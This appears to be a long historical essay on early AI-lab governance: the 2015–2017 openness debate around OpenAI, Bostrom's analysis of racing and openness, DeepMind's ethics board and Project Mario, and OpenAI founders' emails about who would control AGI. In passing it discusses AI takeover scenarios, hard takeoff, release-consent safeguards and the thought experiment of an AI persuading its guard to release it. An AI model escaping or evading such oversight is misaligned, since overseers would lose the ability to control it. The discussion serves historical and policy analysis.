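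Alexander then asked which danger could justify the risk. If one company slowly came to dominate AI, as Microsoft had desktop software, competitors and governments would have time to respond. If an AI could defeat a government before it had time to respond, then a hard takeoff was possible after all. And if that AI also obeyed its owner, publishing the research would give it to Dr. Evil. He found no case in which openness was worth the risk. But he reached this conclusion partly by treating concentrated power as a minor evil, and joked that Larry Page of Google might be no worse a ruler than some existing ones. His argument is therefore less convincing for someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction.

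Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed such a process four weeks earlier, in an email to Musk on 20 November that OpenAI later published. He said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The rule was only a proposal, but Altman made it three weeks before he told Levy that everything would be available to everyone.

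### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk about the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He presumed Musk realised that open sourcing was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach "is actually very dangerous and in fact may increase the risk to the world". He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments, mentioned "other important considerations" without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

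The sender's name was blacked out in the version of this email released in 2024, but an exhibit from Musk's lawsuit, which a newsletter posted in August 2026, shows that it was Hassabis (Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026)). His identity affects how strong the exchange is as evidence, because an anonymous sender could have been any worried reader of Alexander's blog. Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI most wanted to rival, and he was saying publicly that the danger was decades away.

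Hassabis had a reason to dislike OpenAI's promise to publish, because DeepMind and OpenAI were competing for the same researchers and the promise attracted them. But DeepMind could have used anything OpenAI published for free, so if he had cared only about winning, he might have kept quiet. The email doesn't contradict his public timeline, since a plan can be dangerous even if its worst effects are decades off. It does show that he took the possibility of a hard takeoff and a careless developer seriously at a time when he was telling general audiences that AI was like any powerful technology.

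Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He began with a fair summary of Alexander's argument, which was that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute the reasoning or say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was.

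He then wrote that once OpenAI was closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI "after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, with Altman and Brockman copied in.

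Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, but Sutskever didn't mention the one Altman had given Levy three weeks before, that many similar AIs would keep a bad actor in check. The only benefit of openness Sutskever named was that it would help OpenAI to hire.

The email is weaker evidence than it first appears. Sutskever wrote it quickly, on a Saturday in the New Year holiday, to colleagues who already knew the public argument, so he had no need to repeat it. He gave recruitment as his reason for sharing the science in the short term, but he may have had other reasons for wanting many people to have AI later. Musk's one-word reply is even harder to interpret. He may have been agreeing with everything, or only with the general idea that OpenAI could become less open when it needed to. But none of the four men objected in the published exchange, and it includes no reply to Hassabis.

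### What Brockman was prepared to tell Wired

Eleven weeks later Brockman had a chance to correct the public message, when a fact checker for a Wired article about OpenAI asked whether the company was giving away all its research. On 21 March he sent Musk a draft answer. He wrote that OpenAI thought giving away its research was best in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research.

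The fact checker also asked whether OpenAI believed that putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection against a malicious one in private hands. Brockman repeated the argument that many agents with similar abilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". He called this the most promising path, but added, "I wouldn't claim we have all the answers". He said OpenAI was building an organisation that could look for the answers and act on them whatever they turned out to be. Musk replied "Sounds good" the same morning.

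Brockman's draft is much closer to Sutskever's email than to Altman's promise. He made the same distinction between the research and its benefits, and said openly that OpenAI might hold something back. Unlike Sutskever, he did not mention recruitment, and wrote that OpenAI published because that was most likely to benefit the world. He also made secrecy sound like an exception for a particular dangerous technology, whereas Sutskever expected OpenAI as a whole to become less open as it approached its goal.

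These were answers to a fact checker, so they show what Brockman was willing to have printed, not what Wired's readers saw. They are still evidence that the founders had not agreed to keep the qualification secret. By about the second half of 2017, it was on OpenAI's mission page, which said that OpenAI would not keep information private "for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

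### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom was the first to treat the question carefully, in a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom, 2016). The report was public by 4 May, when a daily list of links recommended it (O'Reilly's *Four short links*, 2016), and a journal published a later version in 2017. In that version he thanks Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, among others, for comments. Bostrom was not an outsider to the dispute, since he was worried about superintelligence himself, but he gives more space to the case for openness than Alexander did.

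Bostrom separates the control problem from what he calls the political problem of getting the people in charge of AI to use it for the common good. Musk and Altman had mostly addressed the political problem. Alexander thought that if nobody solved the control problem, it would hardly matter who owned the AI.

Bostrom reached much the same conclusion about control as Alexander. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race is closer. Suppose it takes another six months to make a working AI safe. A team with a two-year lead can take the six months and stay ahead, but a team with a two-week lead has to choose between safety and winning. A team with a small lead faces the same choice if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more teams are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

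This argument depends on whoever builds advanced AI first gaining an advantage large enough to make a delay harmful. A hard takeoff would create such an advantage, but other things might too, such as the first company taking most of a market.

Bostrom also called Altman's claim that many AIs would keep one another in check "quite problematic". He pointed out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw and fail together instead of correcting one another. Openness makes this more likely because it encourages laboratories to copy a common design. Attacking may also be easier than defending. If one person can cheaply engineer a microbe that is very expensive to protect against, giving the same technology to more well-meaning people doesn't remove the danger.

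He was more sympathetic to Musk on the political problem. A closer race makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to keep all the benefits. But sharing algorithms would not give everyone equal power, because people would still have very unequal access to computing power and data. Influence would go largely to those who already had money. If computers were already fast enough and only one idea was missing, openness could even make it more likely that a small group would take control.

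Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model, which he admits is unrealistic. Building AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and a team of n researchers has found it with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny).

The team's chance of finding all k ideas is therefore (q/p)^k times the lone researcher's. Suppose the lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding any given idea in the time available. A team of ten then has a 63 per cent chance, about 6.6 times as high. If building AI takes five ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed. But if everyone has shared the first four ideas, the team is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Ten people working alone would then have the same chance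 between them as the team, so one of them could easily build AI first. Altman had thought it unlikely that a "lone wolf in a garage" would build superhuman AI, but publishing everything would make that more likely.

Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. Outsiders can spot dangers that a laboratory's own staff would rather ignore, since it is easier to fool yourself about a system's safety than about its capability. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good, and sharing goals and plans was generally good. Openness could also speed up progress and bring the benefits sooner, which matters a lot to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, because almost 1 per cent of them die each year. But he thought the effects of a closer race were negative overall from the standpoint of reducing existential risk.

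Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, showed that a laboratory could choose what to publish and what to withhold in more than one way. She thought that releasing all the code for an AGI would be "extremely unsafe", but that publishing papers was less risky because it is hard to rebuild a system from a description. A laboratory could also publish the code that sets the machine's goal and withhold the code that makes it good at pursuing that goal, so that people could check what the machine was meant to do without being able to run it. She suggested that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

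### Starting open and closing later

Bostrom's paper also discusses the plan in Sutskever's email, though it doesn't mention the email, which was still private. He thought that a project could reasonably start open and become closed at the right time. He noted that openness helps with recruitment because ambitious young researchers want to build a reputation. If dangerous AI was a long way off, a laboratory that published in 2016 for this reason would probably do little harm, because its results would probably have spread by the time such AI arrived anyway.

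But Bostrom saw a problem with planning to stop sharing later, which Sutskever did not mention. One of the main reasons for favouring openness is the hope that it will stop anyone from monopolising advanced AI. Bostrom wrote that a policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to sharing if the laboratory can reverse it. If OpenAI planned to stop sharing once its work became powerful, the public could not rely on its openness for protection against a powerful company. The laboratory would also have to recognise the right moment to stop, when rivals who have learned from its papers may be close behind.

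Sutskever's explanation of the word "Open" creates a similar problem. If OpenAI shares the "fruits" of AI with everyone but keeps the science, people might get new medicines or cheaper goods but have no AI of their own to use against a bad actor. OpenAI could let everyone use its system over the internet, which would preserve part of Altman's balance, but it could also cut off their access. If it stopped sharing its science at the critical moment, it would become the small group with an AI superpower that Musk had warned about. That might still be safer than publishing, if the group was careful and kept its word. But this safety argument differs from the one the founders gave Levy because it relies on trusting OpenAI.

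### How far the public message misled

Altman's statement that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone was misleading when he made it, because he had already proposed a rule for withholding dangerous technology. As early as June 2015 he had written to Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". The founders were more careful in the launch post, where they said only that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" (OpenAI). Altman may have been speaking loosely in an interview, but he was answering a direct question about superhuman AI, which was the case his rule was for.

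The broader claim, that AI would be safer if many people had it, was probably sincere. In the same email of June 2015, Altman told Musk that he wanted to use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", because a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. He was not yet addressing the public or recruiting for a company, though he did want Musk's support. He evidently believed in spreading the power of AI widely but doubted that OpenAI should publish everything. In the Levy interview he presented spreading that power and publishing everything as the same thing, and well-informed readers believed him. Hassabis and Alexander both argued against a plan to open-source AI that the founders did not fully intend to carry out.

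There is fair evidence that the founders thought wide access to AI would make it safer, but hardly any that they thought publishing their research would. The readers Altman misled most were probably the researchers OpenAI was trying to hire. Some of them may have turned down higher salaries partly because they expected always to work in the open. If Altman did put the board's power over releases in their contracts, they could at least have learned of it before they signed.

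## What did DeepMind's founders say and arrange in private?

Google promised to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. Over the next three years, DeepMind's founders pointed to the board when people asked who oversaw their work, but did not say who sat on it. Journalists and biographers have since learned that the board first met in August 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and may never have met again. The founders then tried for several years to loosen Google's control over their technology.

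### The ethics board

The founders set two conditions for selling DeepMind to Google, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 80 interviews. Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI.

The second condition, an ethics board, was unusual. A company might set up such a board to deal with privacy or medical data, but DeepMind's founders wanted outsiders to oversee AGI, which did not exist. Their best system at the time played Atari games. They used bargaining power on this condition, which is better evidence that they took the dangers of AGI seriously than anything they told a reporter.

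The board then took more than eighteen months to meet. Metz and colleagues date its first meeting to 14 August 2015, so it had not yet met when Suleyman refused that June to say who its members were or what powers they would have, and he may have had little to reveal. Hassabis's remark to the BBC in September is harder to excuse, because he said Google was still setting up the board when it had met the month before. Perhaps he felt the board didn't count as set up after one bad meeting. But the BBC's readers would have thought a safeguard was coming, when the board had probably already met for the last time.

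In March 2016, Hassabis expected to release "shortly" the names of a different board, which was internal to DeepMind. DeepMind later declined to say who sat on the ethics board, and reporters kept asking what had become of it. In October 2017, the company published the names of the outside fellows of its Ethics & Society unit, but they advised a research group rather than overseeing AGI.

Suleyman pressed Google hardest for a board on ethics and safety, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a 2026 biography of Hassabis. He was also the founder who called existential risk a distraction. But he could want a board without sharing Legg's fears, because one with real powers could have dealt with the nearer problems he cared about as well as with AGI.

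### The warning to Musk

Hassabis met Musk in 2012 at a conference run by the investment fund of Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major backer, and later visited him at SpaceX. Over lunch there, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a catastrophe on Earth. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, reports that Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of catastrophes. Hassabis said machines could become superintelligent and might even decide to dispose of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what it was doing.

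Metz and colleagues give nearly the same account, in which Hassabis said the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too.

Journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the 2026 biography *The Infinity Machine*, gave the conversation a different tone in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. In his account, Hassabis and Musk were comparing the importance of their projects when Hassabis remarked that his AI could build its own rocket and follow Musk to Mars. Musk replied that he wanted to do AI too, and tried to buy DeepMind. Musk's bid came more than a year after the lunch, so Mallaby was merging separate events for a live audience.

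Hassabis raises the danger in all three versions, but it is hard to tell whether he meant it as a warning or a boast. He needed investors and was good at getting their interest. He had spent a year preparing for his first meeting with Thiel, whom he won over by talking about chess. His remark to Musk that AI could wipe out humanity on two planets also implied that DeepMind was doing the most important work in the world. Still, if he had only wanted money, he could have talked about curing diseases, as he often did later.

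The conversation doesn't contradict Hassabis's public claim that the danger was decades away, because he gave Musk no date in any of these accounts. But he was more specific with Musk, speaking of machines getting rid of people, than he was with the BBC in 2015, when he said there were "valid concerns" without saying what they were.

It also changes the meaning of his later public role as the calm expert who answered Musk's warnings, because he had helped to alarm Musk. He was trying to calm Musk when he gave him the "anti-pep talk" that MIT Technology Review reported.

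### Why the founders sold to Google

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent. He believed independence was the best way to keep the company's technology from becoming dangerous, according to Metz and colleagues, but he gave it up because he needed money.

Thiel's fund had put about $2.25 million into DeepMind in 2010. His partners later asked what the product was. As Mallaby recalled it, Hassabis answered roughly that this was the biggest invention in human history, and asked why they were worried about a product. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto auctioned themselves to technology companies. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. DeepMind was a small London company, and it could not expect to keep its own staff for long if three researchers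 cost that much.

Google offered $650 million for DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders a bigger personal payout, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not accept their conditions on military use and oversight. If this account is right, the founders gave up money for safety.

Mallaby gives a less noble account of the same choice, in which Hassabis already preferred Google and met Zuckerberg mainly to make Google hurry. Over dinner Zuckerberg was thrilled about AI, but he was just as thrilled when Hassabis mentioned augmented reality and 3D printing. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much AI mattered. Both accounts may be true, since Hassabis could have disliked both Zuckerberg's attitude and his refusal of the conditions, but the conditions are less decisive in Mallaby's account.

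Musk tried to stop the sale. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, looked for money to buy DeepMind themselves, and during a party in Los Angeles they shut themselves in a closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk argued that Larry Page of Google should not control the future of AI. Isaacson reports the call, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis refused because Musk didn't have enough computers.

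The founders chose the buyer with the most computing power and attached safety conditions to the deal. They seem to have had no way to make Google appoint the board quickly, because Google owned DeepMind from January 2014 whether or not the board existed.

### One project, in a secluded place

Hassabis hoped that a single team would build AGI, which Mallaby calls the "singleton" vision. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists "in a secluded research center" to work only on safe superintelligence. According to later accounts, Hassabis also talked of finishing AGI in a bunker.

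Mallaby traces the idea to two models: the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted boy who trains on a space station to save humanity from aliens. The idea came up in conversation from time to time, more as a hope than a worked-out plan.

The single-project plan addresses the problem of racing. A team with no rivals would never face the choice between safety and winning that Bostrom described, and could take its time. A rival would be slow to appear if the best researchers had all joined the team, and nobody could copy their results if they worked in seclusion. The team would also need to recognise when its machine was becoming dangerous, as Legg's earlier idea of a parent organisation for several AGI teams had required.

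The project would work only if everyone capable of building AGI joined it or fell behind it, and if the people in charge were trustworthy, because nobody outside could check them. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they feared such a concentration of power. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model, because many of its scientists joined out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years after the United States did.

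Mallaby told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he had planned to be tactful about comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but Hassabis made the comparison himself. Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first London office stood near the street crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Mallaby summed up Hassabis's attitude as "we are the new Manhattan Project". Those may not be Hassabis's exact words, and Hassabis was reminiscing years later. But if he thought this way at the time, he had nuclear technology in mind when he publicly compared AI to "any powerful technology".

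The plan also helps to explain why he said at Asilomar in January 2017 that people had not thought enough about how many very powerful systems there should be. He had evidently thought about it and preferred a single system, but he does not say so in the partial transcription that survives.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Musk's office, overlooking the rocket factory. Metz and colleagues got these details from three people familiar with the meeting. Isaacson, who calls the board a "safety council", lists Page, Hassabis, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others. Musk was a member and hosted the meeting.

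It was strange to call this group independent. Page and Schmidt ran the company that owned DeepMind, Hassabis ran DeepMind, and Musk had invested in it and tried unsuccessfully to buy it. The founders had asked for technologists and ethicists, but none of the five men was an ethicist.

Two of the board's members, Musk and Page, had also fallen out over the danger it was meant to prevent. At Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, they argued in front of other guests. Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, say the men stopped speaking to each other soon afterwards.

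Isaacson reports much the same dialogue but places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. In his account, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution. One of the two dates may be wrong, or the men may have had the argument more than once, because Musk raised the subject with Page repeatedly.

The board does not seem to have decided anything, and the quarrel between Musk and Page may explain why. A safety board needs to agree on what counts as a disaster, but Musk thought the replacement of people by machines would be the worst possible outcome, while Page thought it might be progress. No rule about AGI could have satisfied both. Page also had no need to compromise, because his company owned DeepMind and Musk no longer had a stake in it.

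Musk concluded that the council was worthless, and told Isaacson so in cruder terms. Isaacson writes that this disappointment led Musk to hold dinners about AI safety, to warn President Obama and finally to found OpenAI with Altman. But Isaacson dates the Obama meeting to May 2015, and Metz and colleagues date the SpaceX meeting to three months later. If both dates are right, Musk was already looking for other ways to counter Google before the council first met.

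Mallaby tells the story from DeepMind's side. He writes that Musk and Hoffman came to SpaceX as invited guests, heard DeepMind's plans, and "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis by backing a rival. Hassabis was angry, and Mallaby compares the founding of OpenAI to the serpent's arrival in Eden.

The emails that later came out in Musk's lawsuit make Mallaby's version hard to accept as it stands. Altman suggested an AI laboratory to Musk in May 2015, and in June the two were discussing how open its work should be, so Musk can't have got the idea from a meeting in August. He may have learned something useful there about DeepMind's plans, but nobody has said what it was. His conduct looks worse in one respect than Mallaby suggests, because unless he told Hassabis what he was considering, he sat on DeepMind's safety board while planning to compete with the company. The emails don't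 show that Hoffman knew of the plan by then.

Mallaby's picture of AI before OpenAI as an Eden is also too innocent, because several rich companies were already competing for the same researchers. Google had its own AI group, Google Brain, alongside DeepMind. Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind, and the Chinese company Baidu had bid against Google for Hinton and his students in 2012. None of these companies had agreed to join a single project led by Hassabis.

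OpenAI's founding didn't frighten DeepMind commercially. DeepMind had tried hard to stop Sutskever from leaving Google, but Mallaby says it was otherwise "super chill" about its new rival because it was so far ahead, and it stayed that way until OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. If Hassabis wasn't worried about losing to OpenAI, he had less reason to invent a safety argument when he emailed Musk in January 2016 to warn that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. He may still have been angry, though, and sent a sharp email for that reason.

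### Project Mario

After the failure at SpaceX, DeepMind's founders tried to change who governed the company. They called the effort Project Mario, according to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* and an excerpt from it in the magazine Colossus.

They proposed a new board with nine seats. DeepMind and Alphabet, Google's parent company, would each fill three seats, and independent members would hold the other three. A majority would take five votes, so if the two companies disagreed and each voted as a bloc, either would need two of the three independents to win.

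This would have given outsiders far more power than they had at SpaceX. Alphabet would have had to fund a laboratory it no longer controlled. DeepMind's founders would have made a concession too, since Alphabet and the outsiders together could have outvoted them. If the founders had wanted only independence, they would have asked for a majority. But much would have depended on who chose the outsiders, since people who admired Hassabis might have voted with him automatically.

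The founders negotiated with Page, who ran Alphabet, and with Sundar Pichai, who had become chief executive of Google. Page had talked about superintelligence for years and had wanted DeepMind since he saw its Atari system, whereas Pichai was running a business. *Book review* reports considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017. The reviewer thought Pichai came across as a bit short-sighted about what AI might become, and that Google's founders understood it better but were no longer active enough in the company to outweigh him.

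DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside Google, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. In Mallaby's account, Hoffman had helped to double-cross Hassabis two years before.

The $5 billion was five times what OpenAI's backers had pledged at its launch. Mallaby has said that Google eventually spent nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research, and at that rate the money would have lasted a little over five years. A laboratory that expected AGI to take many decades would have needed much more, from later investors or from products.

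In June 2017 the founders told DeepMind's staff about the plan at a company meeting. They had not reached a final agreement with Google, so they risked disappointing the staff. They did not tell the public about the plan. When DeepMind launched its Ethics & Society unit that October, its leaders had long been trying to take control of their most important technology away from Google, which owned it.

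The talks continued for almost four more years. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over, The Wall Street Journal reported the next month in an article quoted by Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had demanded an independent board in 2014, and at the height of Project Mario they had wanted to limit Alphabet to a third of the votes. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023.

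### How far other evidence supports Mallaby

Mallaby's biography is the fullest account of these events, and it relies heavily on Hassabis, their central figure. Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The Critic, a British magazine, also notes that Hassabis cooperated at length. Mallaby also interviewed colleagues, critics and rivals.

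That much access is useful for finding out what Hassabis hoped for and whom he blamed, but less useful for judging whether he was right. By the time of the interviews, he had lost his lead to OpenAI and was fighting to get it back. He comes off well in a story where he wanted one careful project and Musk and Altman started a race. He may also have remembered his early worries as clearer than they were, now that worrying about AI had become respectable.

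Mallaby shows some independence from Hassabis, describing ways in which Hassabis's preference for science over engineering held DeepMind back. The reviewer on LessWrong thought most of the book was carefully researched and listed only small faults, such as Mallaby placing the Future of Life Institute in Oxford when he meant the Future of Humanity Institute.

Mallaby is less precise when he speaks than when he writes. In the passage a reviewer quotes from his book, Hassabis told him five months after ChatGPT became popular that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby said Hassabis made the remark right after ChatGPT's release. The slip is trivial, but it is a reason to trust the book over the talk on dates and wording, including those of the 2012 lunch.

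The best independent support for Project Mario is the Wall Street Journal's 2021 report, published five years before the book and a year and a half before ChatGPT. People familiar with the founders' plans told the Journal that the founders had considered a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of the same report, adds that they also considered a partial spin-out. So the founders did seek independence, and they gave safety as a reason well before the race with OpenAI made it convenient to do so.

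The evidence for the details is weaker. Mallaby is the main source for the nine-seat board, the $5 billion target and Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion. He is unlikely to have invented or badly misunderstood the pledge, because Hoffman is a public figure who could easily deny it. The SpaceX meeting is better supported, because Isaacson and the New York Times reporters both described it in 2023, but their accounts are not wholly independent of Hassabis, who spoke to all of them.

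### Safety, independence and money

The founders had ordinary reasons for wanting to leave Google, or at least to have more freedom within it. Most people who sell a company and stay on to run it would like more freedom from the new owner, whatever the company makes. Hassabis had also been unenthusiastic about joining Google. He saw himself as a scientist, and Pichai wanted results sooner than Hassabis did.

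The founders had a financial reason to stay with Google. Hassabis had sold DeepMind partly because he hated raising funds, and Google gave him a research budget that few investors would have matched. Giving that up for $5 billion in outside pledges would have been a sacrifice, and a structure borrowed from non-profit groups would have been an odd choice for people who wanted to get richer. Greed is therefore an unlikely motive, but it is unclear from this whether the founders were motivated by concern for safety or by a wish to be in charge.

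Project Mario also fitted badly with the hope for a single project. If DeepMind had left, Google would still have had its computers, Google Brain and good reason to build AGI itself. There would then have been three leading laboratories instead of two. Hassabis may have thought that good governance mattered more than the number of competitors, or that his team would stay so far ahead that the others would not matter. He may also have wanted independence badly enough to overlook the problem.

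By 2017 Hassabis and his co-founders had come close to the view Musk gave Hassabis in 2013, that Page should not control the future of AI. But while Musk had wanted to buy DeepMind, and later to spread AI widely, they wanted to keep building AI themselves, under a board on which they would hold a third of the seats.

DeepMind's founders probably saw little difference between safety and their own independence. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman told the reporters that he saw no contradiction in building a technology that worried him, because the aim was to reduce its harms and keep its benefits. People who think this way can sincerely describe almost any increase in their own power as a safety measure. A vote against DeepMind by the proposed board's independent members would have tested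 the founders' sincerity, but Google never allowed the board to form.

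## What did OpenAI's founders write to one another about AGI?

OpenAI's founders wrote to one another far more often about who would control AGI than about whether anyone could control it. Their published emails begin in May 2015, when Altman told Musk that AI would be developed whatever they did. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk he might become a dictator. Few of the emails mention AI killing people, but in January 2018 Brockman ranked that danger above losing to a rival.

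### Altman's case for building it anyway

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and expected to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn something like start-up pay if the project worked. He said they would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

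Altman didn't explain why he thought AI was unstoppable. Earlier that year he had asked every government to regulate the people building superhuman machines, so he evidently thought laws could make the work slower or safer, even if they couldn't prevent it.

Altman's conclusion also depends on conditions he didn't discuss in the email. Even if somebody is bound to build AI, a new laboratory helps only if it is more careful than Google, has a real chance of finishing first, and doesn't make Google hurry. If it came second, the world would still get Google's AI, possibly sooner and after less testing. But if Altman was right that AI was inevitable, staying out would have left the decisions to people who worried about it less. DeepMind's founders justified their own work in much the same way.

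Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google, and Musk didn't need him to, having already tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind.

### The plans of June 2015

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller proposal, in which he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". He did not say who would work on safety or how anyone would test for it. He was much more specific about the rest of the proposal, including the size of the first team (seven to ten people), the building it would use and who would govern it.

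Altman proposed five governors: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Altman wanted AI to empower individuals, but where it wasn't obvious what was good for the world, "the 5 of us would decide". By November he had dropped Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz from the planned board and added Sutskever.

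Altman's most practical safety idea in the proposal was to give researchers a large financial upside that was "uncorrelated to what they build", in the form of shares in Y Combinator's start-ups. These shares would be worth just as much if a system stayed in the laboratory, so researchers would have less reason to overlook its faults. Musk complained in November that the arrangement muddied people's incentives. OpenAI used a version of it anyway, and in February 2016 Brockman was still offering recruits Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company in which employees could earn a capped return on OpenAI's own success, which brought back the conflict of interest that Altman had wanted to remove.

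Altman also described his plan for a letter about regulation that he and Musk had been discussing. He wanted to release it once the laboratory was running, with a message like "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

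Altman had a fair reason to wait, because a call for rules is more convincing from someone who would have to obey them. But after the launch he would be asking governments to restrict his own laboratory. The letter does not come up again in the published emails, and it is unclear whether he finished it. The closest proposal in the later emails is Brockman's much weaker suggestion, in January 2018, that OpenAI should give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice".

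### The second key

In October 2015 Altman suggested a Safety Board. According to Field, Altman and Musk would be its first two members, and they might add three more over the following year. Altman called it the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous". The phrase recalls missile systems that need two people to turn separate keys, so that nobody can launch alone. Similarly, the laboratory would need the board's agreement to release anything that could be dangerous. Musk replied that governance was "critical", because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

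Requiring a second person's approval is a safeguard only if that person is willing to refuse. Altman and Musk, neither of whom was a safety researcher, were founding the laboratory and raising its money, so they would have been under pressure to approve what it made.

By 20 November the plan no longer included a separate board, and the consent rule Altman proposed that day relied on OpenAI's ordinary board of directors. This was a weaker check, because the directors running the laboratory would also approve its releases. One of the three directors, Sutskever, was about to become its research director.

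Both versions covered only the release of a system. Controlling release is a sensible way to keep dangerous code from criminals, but it does less to protect against a superintelligent machine, which might do harm before anyone proposed releasing it. Altman knew this, because earlier that year he had cited the thought experiment in which an AI persuades its guard to let it out.

In his reply, Musk objected to Y Combinator's role and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it, but he did not mention the consent rule. It is unclear whether the founders ever adopted the rule. Field's summary of OpenAI's articles of incorporation doesn't mention it, but Altman had meant to put it in the bylaws, a separate document.

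OpenAI later set up a deployment safety board to review new models before release. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said "no". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati now runs a rival company, but she was speaking under oath. If she is right, Altman, who had proposed such a check in 2015, later gave a colleague a false reason for skipping one.

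### How near they thought AGI was

On 19 February 2016 Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", which did not sound "super hard" to him. He thought the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He wrote that it might not pass 50 per cent in two to three years but would probably pass 10 per cent.

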